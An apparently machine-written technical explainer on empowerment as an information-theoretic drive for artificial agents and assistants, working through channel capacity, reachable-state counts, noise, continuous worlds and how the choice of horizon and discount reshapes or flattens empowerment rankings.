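# Horizon and discounting problems in empowerment objectives

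## What is empowerment, and why might a machine be built to increase it?

Empowerment, usually expressed in bits, measures how much an agent's actions can determine what happens later. An agent has zero bits if everything it might do leads to the same result, one bit if it can reliably choose between two results, and two bits if it can reliably choose among four. The agent may be a bacterium, a robot, a computer program or a person, and the calculation does not require knowing what the agent wants. Since 2005, researchers have used empowerment as a drive for artificial agents that have no task. More recently, some have proposed that machine assistants should act to increase the empowerment of the people they serve instead of guessing what those people want.

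Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire introduced the idea in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). Engineers have to design and adjust a new utility function, a numerical score for how desirable each situation is, for each adaptive system and task. The three wanted a single function that would suit any body in any surroundings and that an agent could work out from its immediate situation. They noticed that high rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, that money lets people do more things, and that a good rule in board games such as Othello is to prefer positions with more available moves. Such advantages are worth having before one knows how one will use them, which led to their maxim, "everything else being equal, keep your options open". Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, cited in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic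 Motivation* (2014), provides a parallel in psychology. People learn to avoid situations where their actions have random effects or none, and being stuck in one can harm their mental health.

### States, actions and channels

Calculating empowerment requires a model of the agent's world, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment (for example, where a robot stands and which doors are open), and a set of actions the agent can take in one time step. For every state and action, it gives the probability of each possible next state. An MDP normally also includes a reward, a number for how good each step is, but empowerment doesn't use it.

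The rest is information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about something before one observes it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right, and a two-headed coin has none. Mutual information is the drop in entropy that comes from learning something else. For an action A and the state S′ that follows it,

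$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A)$$

where the last term is the uncertainty about the state that remains for someone who knows which action the agent took. If the action settles the outcome, no uncertainty remains. If the action makes no difference, all of it remains and the mutual information is zero.

In Shannon's theory of communication, a channel, such as a telephone line, is a set of probabilities for what the receiver gets, given what the sender sends. The amount of information that gets through, called mutual information, depends partly on the sender, since someone who always transmits the same symbol conveys nothing even over a perfect line. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve, so it depends only on the channel. Klyubin and colleagues treated the world as a channel whose input is the agent's actions and whose output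 is what the agent later perceives. The capacity of this channel is the agent's empowerment.

### A noisy channel by hand

Suppose a robot stands between two rooms and has two actions, left and right. The floor is slippery. With probability 3/4 the robot ends up in the room it aimed for, and with probability 1/4 in the other. Someone who knows which way it aimed is still uncertain about the room by

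$$H(S' \mid A) = -\tfrac{3}{4}\log_2\tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2\tfrac{1}{4} = 0.311 + 0.5 = 0.811 \text{ bits.}$$

This figure is the same for both actions, so it does not depend on how often the robot picks each, but H(S′) does. If the robot aims left half the time, it ends up in each room half the time, and H(S′) is 1 bit, the maximum for two rooms. The mutual information is then 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits. If it aims left nine times in ten, it ends up on the left with probability 0.7, H(S′) falls to 0.881 bits, and the mutual information is 0.070 bits. Choosing each action half the time maximizes the mutual information, so the channel capacity, and with it the robot's empowerment, is 0.189 bits. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, calculates about 0.19 bits for a channel with the same error rate. On a dry floor the robot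 would have a full bit, so slipping one time in four reduces its empowerment by about four fifths.

### Why the definition takes a maximum

In the slippery room, equally likely actions happen to be the best input, so that example doesn't show why the definition needs a maximum. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) illustrates the reason with an agent that has 100 actions. Ninety-nine of them lead to state 1, and the last one leads to state 2. There is no noise, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the outcome. The paper measures it in nats, which use the natural logarithm instead of base 2 (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

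If the agent picks all 100 actions equally often, it reaches state 2 once in a hundred times, and the mutual information is

$$-0.01\ln 0.01 - 0.99\ln 0.99 \approx 0.056 \text{ nats,}$$

which Jung and colleagues give as about 0.05. By that figure the agent has almost no influence. Yet it can plainly bring about either of two states whenever it likes. The capacity calculation gives half the probability to the odd action and spreads the other half over the remaining ninety-nine, and the result is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, or exactly one bit. Under equal probabilities the answer depends on how many buttons do the same thing. Capacity depends only on the different results.

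The discrepancy grows as action sequences get longer. In a three-state world from the same paper, one state offers two distinct outcomes, but most long action sequences from it end in a trap. With equally likely sequences, the effective number of outcomes drops from 2 for a single step to 1.14 for five steps, where there are 32 sequences. With the maximum, it stays at 2 throughout.

Taking the maximum also overstates the agent's abilities, because it assumes the agent can pick out the one useful action in a hundred. The maximum is also hard to compute. The usual method, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, starts with equal probabilities and repeatedly shifts weight towards actions with more distinctive outcomes until the value converges. Five actions and ten steps give nearly ten million sequences, and the computation per round grows with the square of that number.

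### The n-step formula

Most worlds show their structure only after several steps, so the standard definition replaces the single action by a sequence. The n-step empowerment of a state s is

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n \mid S_0 = s)$$

Here A₁ to Aₙ are the next n actions, Sₙ is the state after the last of them, and the maximum is taken over all probability distributions over whole action sequences. The number n is the horizon. Only the state after exactly n steps enters the formula, not the states the agent passes through on the way. In a deterministic world, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps.

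The action probabilities in the formula serve only to measure empowerment, and the agent never acts on them. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, suggest imagining the agent without its controller, to study only what its body could do. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, likewise use the action sequences only for the agent's internal planning. An agent that seeks empowerment computes it for the states within reach and moves towards those where it is high.

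The designer also decides what counts as an outcome. The 2005 definition measures the effect on the agent's sensor, so influence that the agent cannot perceive adds nothing. The choice of outcome can change the agent's behavior. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged "ant" in an arena with a ball. The ant walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there when every joint angle and position counted as the outcome, but went to the ball when only the ball's position counted.

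### Three distinctions

Under open-loop control an agent fixes all its actions in advance, while under closed-loop control it chooses each action after seeing the current state. The n-step formula assumes open-loop control, so it can miss an agent's influence entirely. Suppose a robot in a corridor moves at random into room 1 or room 2 with equal probability, whatever its first action. Each room has buttons A and B. In room 1, A lights a red lamp and B a blue one, and in room 2 the colours are swapped. Pressing either button also returns the robot to the corridor, so the final states differ only in the colour of the lamp. If the robot chooses its button in advance, it gets red half the time with either choice, so its two-step empowerment is zero. If it sees which room it is in before pressing, it can choose the colour, which gives it one bit of empowerment.

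Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, guessed that feedback of this kind would make little difference in most scenarios and would be much harder to compute. More recently, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, include such feedback by replacing action sequences with "skills", which are complete ways of behaving that react to the state. They then ask how well the later state reveals which skill the agent chose.

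Potential empowerment is the influence an agent could have from a state if it chose its behaviour to maximise that influence. Effective empowerment is the influence it has under the behaviour it actually follows. Ji and colleagues compare potential empowerment to a hiker standing on a summit with many trails leading down, and effective empowerment to the hiker taking different trails down. In the example with 100 actions, someone who always presses the first button has an effective empowerment of zero, and someone who presses at random has 0.056 nats. Both have a potential empowerment of 0.69 nats. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) adopts the effective version for a machine that assists a person, because the assistant can observe what its user does but has no record of what a more capable user would do.

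Discounting enters in two places. Many recent definitions drop the fixed horizon n and measure influence on the state after a random number of steps K, where

$$P(K=k) = (1-\gamma_{\text{in}})\,\gamma_{\text{in}}^{\,k-1}$$

The inner discount γ_in, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead influence counts. The average of K is 1/(1 − γ_in), so a factor of 0.5 corresponds to 2 steps on average and a factor of 0.95 to 20. The outer discount belongs to the planner, who has to weigh empowerment now against empowerment later and maximises

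$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_{\text{out}}^{\,t}\,\mathcal{E}(s_t)\Big]$$

With γ_out = 0.9, a bit of empowerment ten steps from now counts about a third as much as a bit now. An agent with a low inner and a high outer discount factor will travel a long way to reach a place where it has many options for the next moment. With a high inner and a low outer factor, it takes whichever step most improves its long-run influence immediately, and will not accept a temporary loss to gain more later. Ji and colleagues use one letter for both factors, as does *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which ties together two settings that could differ.

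### One drive for many goals

Salge and colleagues use the example of a corkscrew to explain why a machine might be built to increase empowerment. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open, and they decide this without thinking through the futures in which they might need it. Being prepared is useful for many goals. From this, Salge and colleagues draw what they call the AI Empowerment Hypothesis, which holds that empowerment provides a motivation that does not depend on any task, and that the behaviour it produces is "beneficial for a range of goal-oriented behaviour". If that is right, a designer who does not know what a robot will have to do can still give it something sensible to do in the meantime.

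Some evidence supports this. Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment in a standard test problem, in which a taxi on a grid of 25 squares has to collect a passenger and deliver them. Empowerment was low in the corners and high in the centre. It also rose at the square where a passenger was waiting and, once the passenger was on board, at the destination. The taxi must visit both squares to complete its task, although the calculation did not include that task. At a much larger scale, Ji and colleagues trained agents on empowerment alone in a version of Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. The agents gathered wood, made tools and fought off zombies, and they reached 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements in each run. The best earlier agents without a task reward reached about 5.5. But the designers still had to decide which kinds of influence were worth having, and they restricted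 the measure to the agent's inventory. If it had covered the agent's health and hunger, a skill for making itself ill would have counted as control.

Salge and colleagues noted that an agent that maximises empowerment will not go to the state someone wants if that state offers few options. Ji and colleagues call their theorems a partial answer to the hypothesis. In worlds with a finite number of states, higher empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for average success at goals drawn at random with no state favoured. The guarantee fails when some states matter more than others, as they usually do to anyone who wants something.

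Researchers extended empowerment from robots to assistants because goals are hard to guess. An assistant that infers what a person wants can go wrong when the person behaves in ways its model doesn't predict, or when the true goal isn't among the candidates it considers. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot wrongly infers B, so the person can't get through. A robot that tries to raise the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It has no reason to open A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C. It doesn't need to know the goal, because it gives the person more options and leaves the choice to them. *AvE* adds that such a robot would clear a blocked hallway, where another might carry the person down it, so that the person remains the one who acts.

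Every version of the measure contains a number, either n or the inner discount, that sets how far ahead influence counts. Du and colleagues treat the horizon as a hyperparameter, a setting that the designer picks, and the definition does not specify its value. Klyubin and colleagues pointed out in 2008 that the measure reflects only those features of the world that the agent's actions can reach within the horizon, so a door eleven steps away has no effect on ten-step empowerment. An assistant that looks ten seconds ahead on someone's behalf and one that looks ten years ahead may treat the same door differently, yet both could correctly claim to be increasing the person's empowerment.

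## Why does empowerment in a deterministic world reduce to counting reachable states?

In a deterministic world, such as a maze on a screen or a sliding puzzle, every action has exactly one result. The n-step formula then reduces to the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in exactly n steps. Salge and colleagues, who favour empowerment, set out the proof in 2013. Critics have since cited the result as a reason to distrust the measure.

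### The proof

A is the whole action sequence, Sₙ is the final state, and N is the number of states in the reachable set. The mutual information to maximise is H(Sₙ) − H(Sₙ | A). The starting state and the action sequence determine the final state, so the conditional entropy H(Sₙ | A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(Sₙ), the uncertainty about the final state.

This uncertainty has a ceiling. The average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so

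$$H(S_n) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)} \;\le\; \log_2 \sum_x p(x)\cdot\frac{1}{p(x)} \;\le\; \log_2 N$$

where the sums run over the final states that have some probability of occurring. Each of them adds exactly 1 to the second sum, which therefore counts them, and there are at most N.

It remains to show that the agent can reach the ceiling. Ji and colleagues do this by picking one action sequence for each reachable state, discarding all the others, and giving each chosen sequence the probability 1/N. Every reachable state then has probability 1/N as well, and the entropy is log₂ N. Hence

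$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}_n(s)|$$

where the bars mean "the number of states in".

The result also holds under closed-loop control, because an agent that knows the rules of a deterministic world can predict every state and learns nothing from observing it. The result changes when the stopping time is random, as in the discounted versions. Someone who knows the agent's plan still doesn't know when the state will be measured, so the conditional entropy of the state is usually above zero.

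### A corridor of five cells

For example, an agent in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, can move left, move right or stay at each step. Moving into an end wall leaves it where it is. The agent has nine possible action sequences over two steps.

| Starting cell | Cells reachable in two steps | Number | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 2.00 bits |
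| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 2.00 bits |
| 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1.58 bits |

An agent that seeks two-step empowerment walks to the middle and stays there. (Longer horizons change the figures, as the next section shows.) Larger worlds work the same way. Salge and colleagues reproduce a map of five-step empowerment in a ten-by-ten maze, with values from 3.46 to 5.52 bits. These values mean that an agent can reach 11 cells from the worst cell and 46 from the best.

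The count does not depend on how good or bad each cell is. If cell 5 is warm and the other four are freezing, an agent in cell 5 still gains 0.74 bits of empowerment by moving to the middle. The empowerment values would be the same if all five cells were freezing or all were warm.

The count also doesn't depend on how much effort a move takes or how hard a state is to find. From the middle cell, three of the nine sequences lead back to the middle and only one leads to each end, but all five cells count equally. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* estimates the count by trying random action sequences and noting the different results. This works because one visit to a state proves that the agent can reach it again by repeating the same actions. In one of the paper's test cases, 91% of random sequences lead to one state and 1% lead to each of nine others.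 By the paper's formula, a hundred tries find 6.7 of the ten states on average, for an estimate of about 2.75 bits. The true figure is 3.32 bits, because the nine rarely reached states count in full.

Empowerment also leaves out the path to the final state. If cell 2 is full of wasps, an agent that walks from the middle to cell 1 gets stung on the way, but the stings don't affect the measure unless the description of the final state includes them. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which proposes a rival measure of power, argues that empowerment can for such reasons give counterintuitive results about an agent's control over the future. It suggests that one could instead measure the agent's influence on the whole trajectory of states under stationary policies, which prescribe the same behaviour whenever the agent is in the same state. In the corridor, policies with one fixed action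 per cell produce seven different two-step paths from the middle (2.81 bits) and four from an end cell (2 bits). This version distinguishes staying in the middle from going to cell 2 and back, but it still only counts paths, so a path through the wasps adds as much as any other.

### Dust on a shelf

The number of reachable states depends on what the designer treats as a separate state. For example, suppose a person can take four steps in either of two rooms. The first room has a shelf with four dusty patches, and at each step the person wipes one patch or leaves it alone. That allows 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 patterns of dust, or 4 bits. The second room has four letters offering a job abroad, a place at university, a house near the family, and a partnership in a friend's business, and the person can accept one. That allows four outcomes, or 2 bits. An assistant that raises four-step empowerment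 would lead the person to the first room.

The ranking of the two rooms depends on what the description of the state includes. One might reply that nobody would include dust. Without it, the first room has one outcome and zero bits, so the letters rank higher. But adding detail can also change the ranking. If the desk holds eight pens and the description records which one the person signs with, the second room has 32 outcomes and 5 bits, which moves the desk above the shelf even though neither room has changed.

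Only distinctions that the agent can control have this effect. If the description also recorded the weather outside, neither figure would change, since no action leads to one kind of weather rather than another. So the designer can safely add any number of irrelevant details that the agent can't affect. The problem comes from trivial details that the agent can easily change, which are common.

Salge and colleagues show the same dependence in a grid with a box in the middle. If the agent can push the box but its sensors don't register the box's position, every cell has the same empowerment, so the agent has no reason to go anywhere. If the sensors do register the position, with the world and actions unchanged, empowerment rises near the box, because walks that end in the same cell but leave the box in different places now count as different outcomes. If the box is too heavy to push, sensing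 it makes no difference, and empowerment is lower near the box because it blocks the agent's way.

Sensing too much detail can also make empowerment the same everywhere. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that senses every action it has taken. In the corridor, all nine two-step sequences would then end in different states, whichever cell the agent started from. Every cell would score log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, so the middle would no longer stand out.

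*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* treats the choice of sensors as a useful control. In its experiments with an agent that rearranges a world of blocks, only the agent's final location counts, so the agent builds things that help it get around. The experiments described earlier do the same thing when they restrict the measure to a ball's position or to an inventory. This is reasonable engineering, but it weakens the claim that empowerment needs no view about what matters, because the designer expresses such a view by choosing the sensors, and a person's life is harder to reduce to a list of sensors than a block world is.

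### What noise changes

With noise, capacity is no longer a plain count of reachable states, because outcomes that the agent can't reliably bring about contribute less. Suppose a draught blows through the first room and, with probability 1/4, puts each patch in the opposite state to the one the person intended. Each patch is then the same channel as the slippery floor in the previous section and carries 0.189 bits. The four patches together carry 0.75 bits, which is less than the letters' 2 bits, even though the description still includes the dust.

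When outcomes are noisy, an agent that can reach more states can have less empowerment. Ji and colleagues compare an agent that can reach either of two states with certainty to one that can aim at any of three, hits its target with probability 23/30, and otherwise lands in one of the other two with equal probability. The first agent has 1 bit of empowerment. The second has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits minus the 1.017 bits of uncertainty that remain once the target is known, or 0.568 bits.

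Noise can also make empowerment depend on how far apart outcomes are. In a plain count of reachable states, two neighbouring cells are as different as two at opposite ends of a building. With a little noise, the possible outcomes of aiming for neighbouring cells overlap, so those cells count as less distinct than distant ones. Salge and colleagues report that this helps when an agent can keep only a few action sequences for its planning. Without noise, two sequences that end side by side look as useful as two that end far apart.

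With noise, the measure also reflects how reliably actions lead to outcomes, but not how important those outcomes are. It gave the right answer in the two rooms because the draught happened to blow on the dust. In most houses dust stays where it is, while jobs and house purchases can fall through. With that kind of noise, the letters would drop below 2 bits and the shelf would keep its 4.

### Continuous worlds

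The worlds so far have had discrete states that can be counted. The deterministic formula breaks down for quantities that vary continuously, such as position, angle and speed. For example, an agent might be able to set a slider to any point along one metre, while a sensor reads the position exactly. Reading to the nearest ten centimetres distinguishes about ten positions, or 3.3 bits, and every further decimal place adds another 3.3 bits. An exact reading has no last decimal place, so the capacity is infinite, whether the slider is one metre long or two.

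Limiting the agent to a finite list of actions makes empowerment finite but not useful. Jung and colleagues tested empowerment on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift the pole in one go and has to swing it back and forth first. With three steps, the agent had 125 action sequences. If each leads to a slightly different angle and speed, every position of the pole gets the same score of log₂ 125, or 6.97 bits.

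One remedy is to group nearby values into bins and count the bins, but Salge and colleagues explain how this can create false differences in empowerment. Suppose an agent moves along a uniform line in steps of 0.2 and the designer rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 it can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so it has one bit of empowerment. From 1.0 it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so it has none. The rounding would be legitimate only if the agent's own sensor were that coarse.

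Jung and colleagues instead added artificial Gaussian noise to each result, which they interpreted as the limited precision of real motors and sensors. With a noise variance of 0.01, an agent that always moved towards higher empowerment swung the pole up and kept it balanced, without any instruction to do so. In a bicycle simulation they used 0.001. They warn that if the variance is too small compared with the distance between outcomes, all outcomes count as distinct and empowerment is near its maximum everywhere. If it is too large, the results of different actions blur together and can't be distinguished. The right variance also depends on the horizon and the length of a time step, so in a continuous world the designer has to choose all three. Jung and colleagues knew no better way to do this than trial and error in each domain.

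Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, look for a definition that doesn't depend on this choice. They start from a deterministic system, add a small error with standard deviation ε, and find that for small ε the capacity splits into two parts. For the slider, with L for its length, the result is roughly

$$\mathcal{E} \approx \log_2 L - \log_2\!\big(\varepsilon\sqrt{2\pi e}\big)$$

With an error of one millimetre, the one-metre slider has about 7.9 bits of empowerment and the two-metre slider has 8.9. With an error of a tenth of a millimetre, they have 11.2 and 12.2. The error changes both values by the same amount, so the longer slider still has exactly one bit more. Daubt and Redder therefore drop the second term and define empowerment as the logarithm of the volume of the reachable set. For a vehicle, they include only the places it can reach in a given time without colliding.

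The argument holds when the error is small and the same in every state. If the ground were icy in one place and dry in another, the dropped term would differ between states and could change their ranking. The new quantity also isn't a number of bits in the earlier sense, because the logarithm of a volume smaller than one unit is negative.

A volume, like a count, depends on how the state is described, though less obviously. Suppose one robot can move anywhere between one and two metres from a lamp, and another anywhere between nine and eleven metres from it. If the state is position, the second robot has twice the range and is one bit ahead. If the state is the lamp's brightness, which falls with the square of the distance, the first robot can vary it between 1 and 0.25 and the second only between 0.012 and 0.008, so the first is ahead by seven and a half bits. Changing the quantity that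 the sensor records can therefore reverse the order, although changing only the units, such as from metres to centimetres, shifts both figures equally and preserves it.

The dust example has a continuous counterpart. Ji and colleagues prove that a designer can build a world in which the agent chooses among any number of target states, all inside an arbitrarily small ball. Empowerment grows without limit as the number of targets rises, even though the targets are so close together that any quantity that varies smoothly with position is nearly the same at all of them.

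### When a count is a fair guide

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* quotes the reduction from Salge and colleagues as part of its case against empowerment. The reduction is a theorem, so it counts against empowerment only if the number of reachable states is a poor guide to what matters, which is false in some worlds.

In their own experiment, Daubt and Redder trained a simulated drone to fly past obstacles to a goal. They multiplied its ordinary reward for being near the goal by a constant times the logarithm of the collision-free volume it could reach within a second. On 100 maps, the drone with the ordinary reward succeeded 82% of the time. Three versions with the added factor succeeded between 89% and 99% of the time, though the best of them took about 7.6 seconds to clear the obstacle instead of 6.6. The size of the benefit is uncertain because they ran no significance tests and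 no comparison with other safety methods. But it is easy to see why the volume would help. A drone needs room to manoeuvre to avoid a wall, and a cubic metre of free air is worth about as much in one direction as in another. The ordinary reward accounts for progress towards the goal, which the volume doesn't measure.

Mazes are favourable for a similar reason. Salge and colleagues report that cells with high five-step empowerment tend to have a short average distance to the other cells, including those more than five steps away. In the corridor, the average distance to a cell is 1.2 steps from the middle and 2 steps from an end. The middle is therefore a good place for an agent to wait if it will later have to fetch something from an unknown location.

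*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) puts this defence in general terms. It holds that empowerment misses important facts about an agent's control over its environment, but conjectures that the number of reachable states gives a lower bound on POWER, the average value an agent can obtain across many possible reward functions. This is because the agent can at least go to the best state within reach. If each state's value is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the best of N states is worth N/(N + 1) on average. That is 0.75 at the end of the corridor, where three cells are within reach, and 0.83 in the middle, where five are.

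By the same formula, the four letters are worth 0.80 and the sixteen dust patterns 0.94. The dust figure is wrong because the formula treats the patterns' values as independent draws. Someone who doesn't care about dust gets the same value from every pattern, so the shelf offers that person a single draw, worth 0.5.

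## How does the verdict change as the horizon grows?

Most of the counts so far used a horizon of two steps, and a different horizon can reverse the rankings. Suppose an agent must go to one of two states, A or B. From A, each of four actions leads to a different dead end, a state the agent can never leave. From B, the agent can choose between two new states, each of which leads to two more, and so on. After n steps, the agent can reach four states from A (2 bits) and 2ⁿ states from B (n bits), so A ranks higher at a horizon of one step and B ranks higher at any horizon beyond two.

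| Horizon | A | B | Where the agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2 bits | 1 bit | A |
| 2 steps | 2 bits | 2 bits | either |
| 3 steps | 2 bits | 3 bits | B |
| 10 steps | 2 bits | 10 bits | B |

The world is the same in every row. An agent that looks one step ahead goes to A and gives up the 1,024 states it could have reached from B in ten steps. It can't correct the mistake later, because A leads only to dead ends.

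No finite horizon rules out such a reversal. For any horizon of n steps, there can be a state that offers no choice for n steps and then doubles its options at every step, and it scores zero. Another state's options can double for n steps and then all lead to the same place, so it scores n bits at horizon n and zero at horizon n + 1. Salge and colleagues call the region within the horizon the agent's "cone of view" and note that the world outside it can be completely different. They report that empowerment in a grid with a movable box tracked how central a state was, but only while the box lay within the horizon. They knew of no general account of which worlds are regular enough for what lies within a short horizon to be a good guide to the rest.

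### From a corridor to a flat landscape

In many ordinary worlds, lengthening the horizon never reverses the order of the states, but the differences between them disappear. In the corridor of five cells, where the agent can move left, move right or stay, the values for one to four steps are as follows.

| Horizon | End cells (1 and 5) | Cells 2 and 4 | Centre (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.00 bits | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
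| 2 steps | 1.58 bits | 2.00 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 3 steps | 2.00 bits | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 4 steps | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |

The centre has higher empowerment than every other cell only when the horizon is two steps. With one step, an agent that starts at the end moves to cell 2 and has no reason to go further. With three steps, it also stops at cell 2, because it can reach the whole corridor from there. With four steps, it can reach the whole corridor from any cell, so empowerment is the same everywhere and the agent has no reason to move.

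A longer corridor makes the two kinds of flatness easier to tell apart. With 101 cells and a ten-step horizon, the 81 cells from 11 to 91 all have 21 reachable cells, or 4.39 bits, because neither wall restricts where the agent can go in ten steps. With a hundred steps, all 101 cells have 6.66 bits because the agent can reach every cell from any of them. With fifty steps, empowerment rises steadily towards the middle, but a designer would have to know the corridor's length to choose fifty.

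Salge and colleagues show the same progression in their ten-by-ten maze. At one step the map reflects only the walls right next to the agent, and an agent in a tiny room can score as high as one in an open field. With more steps, the map begins to show how central each cell is. At a hundred steps the agent can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. An agent that can do everything from everywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another, a problem Salge and colleagues call the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". They conclude that the measure needs agents with limited powers and senses, and leave open how to set the limits.

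Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, tested how the horizon affects learning. They computed empowerment in a gridworld for 1, 3, 5 and 32 steps, and the 32-step map was mostly uniform. They then pre-trained agents to seek empowerment at different horizons and trained them to reach a particular cell, repeating this second stage for every possible goal cell. Pre-trained agents learned their tasks from less experience than agents without pre-training, but the benefit was smaller when the horizon was short or too long. A uniform map would explain the smaller benefit at long horizons, since it rewards all behaviour equally and so gives the agent nothing to learn from. Schneider and colleagues infer that the best horizon depends on the environment. They compared horizons with only one simple learning algorithm, REINFORCE, in one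 gridworld, so the result is stronger evidence that a best horizon exists than that it has any particular value.

In practice, the available computing power often determines the horizon, because each additional step multiplies the number of action sequences by the number of actions (*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, 2026). In deterministic worlds, a program can avoid listing these sequences by computing the states reachable in n + 1 steps from those reachable in n. For noisy worlds, Salge and colleagues describe an approximation that extends only the few sequences that contribute most to empowerment.

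### What survives at very long horizons

The flat end of the corridor table is an instance of a general result. Suppose the world is deterministic and has N states, the agent can get from every state to every other, and it can stay where it is. Staying means that any state it can reach in n steps is also within reach in n + 1 steps, so the reachable set never shrinks. Let d be the number of steps on the longest of all the shortest routes between two states (4 in the corridor). Then

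$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \log_2 N \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every } n \ge d$$

One place where the agent can wait is enough. The agent can go there, use up the spare steps, and then go on to its destination, so the landscape is certain to be flat once n reaches 2d.

In a circular corridor, all cells have the same number of neighbours at every distance, so their empowerment is equal at every horizon. The same is true of the positions of a Rubik's cube, including the solved one. Equal empowerment is accurate in these cases, because the positions offer equally many possibilities. In the straight corridor, however, the centre remains a better place to wait than the end, even at horizons long enough to make their empowerment equal.

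Differences in empowerment can persist at long horizons if some moves are irreversible. Suppose the middle of the five-cell corridor has a trapdoor over a pit with no way out. At long horizons, each corridor cell scores log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, and the pit scores zero. The agent no longer has any reason to prefer one corridor cell over another, but has a strong reason to stay out of the pit. This is useful for a machine that might otherwise destroy something irreplaceable. However, adding the pit also raises each corridor cell's score from 2.32 bits to 2.58, because falling in counts as one more option.

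A long horizon can make an agent avoid an irreversible move, even into a much larger space. Suppose a door at the end of the plain corridor leads into a hall of ten by ten cells, and the agent cannot come back through it. The agent can reach 13 cells in two steps from the middle of the hall, compared with five from the middle of the corridor, so a two-step agent has a reason to go in. At very long horizons, the hall scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and the corridor scores log₂ 105, or 6.71 bits, because the agent can still reach both areas from the corridor. The long-horizon agent therefore stays in the corridor to keep both areas within reach, and never enters the hall.

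The same reasoning applies in any deterministic world with a finite number of states where the agent can always stay put. Any state the agent can eventually reach after a move was also eventually reachable before it, so the agent's actions can lower its long-run empowerment but never raise it. An agent that maximises empowerment at that horizon therefore only tries to avoid losing it.

The long-run measure also doesn't account for delay. Suppose someone locks a person in a room and the door opens after a thousand steps. If another thousand steps are enough to get anywhere, the prisoner has the same 2,000-step empowerment as a free person. If the state describes only the person, and everyone dies and reaches the same final state within some number of steps, then everyone has zero bits of empowerment at any longer horizon. The figure could stay above zero only if the designer included effects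 that outlast the person, such as a house or a will, in the state.

### Worlds in which the values never settle

If the agent can't stay still anywhere, its empowerment may never settle to a long-run value. Suppose a star has a hub and four points, and the agent must move from the hub to a point or from a point back to the hub at every step. Starting from the hub, the agent can be at any of the four points after an odd number of steps, so its empowerment is 2 bits. After an even number, it is always back at the hub, so its empowerment is zero. The pattern is reversed if it starts from a point.

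| Horizon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Point | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The ranking of states by empowerment can reverse every time the horizon n grows by one step, however large n becomes. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives a world where this happens as the first of its three counterexamples to empowerment. A state's empowerment there depends on whether n is even, so it has no limit as n grows. More broadly, the paper argues that the choice of horizon is arbitrary and ignores how much the agent cares about later rewards.

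The alternation is a defect of the definition, but a small change to the world removes it. If the agent can wait at the hub, every state scores log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, from two steps onward. Alternation also requires the two groups of states the agent moves between to differ in size. In the star, one group has four states and the other has one. A chess knight can't stay still and lands on a square of the other colour with each move, but there are 32 squares of each colour, so at long horizons it has 5 bits from every square on an empty board.

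### Worlds too large to exhaust

A very large world can also have a flat landscape, for the opposite reason. Mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty of either variable, so with |𝒜| actions per step and N states,

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) \le \min\big(n\log_2|\mathcal{A}|,\ \log_2 N\big)$$

In a small connected world the agent eventually reaches the limit set by the number of states, but in a large one it may first reach the limit set by the number of action sequences. If every state is like B, with two actions that always lead somewhere new, every state scores the same n bits, even though the agent is far from being able to do everything. Salge and colleagues attribute both cases to a mismatch between the number of things the agent can do and the number of outcomes it can tell apart.

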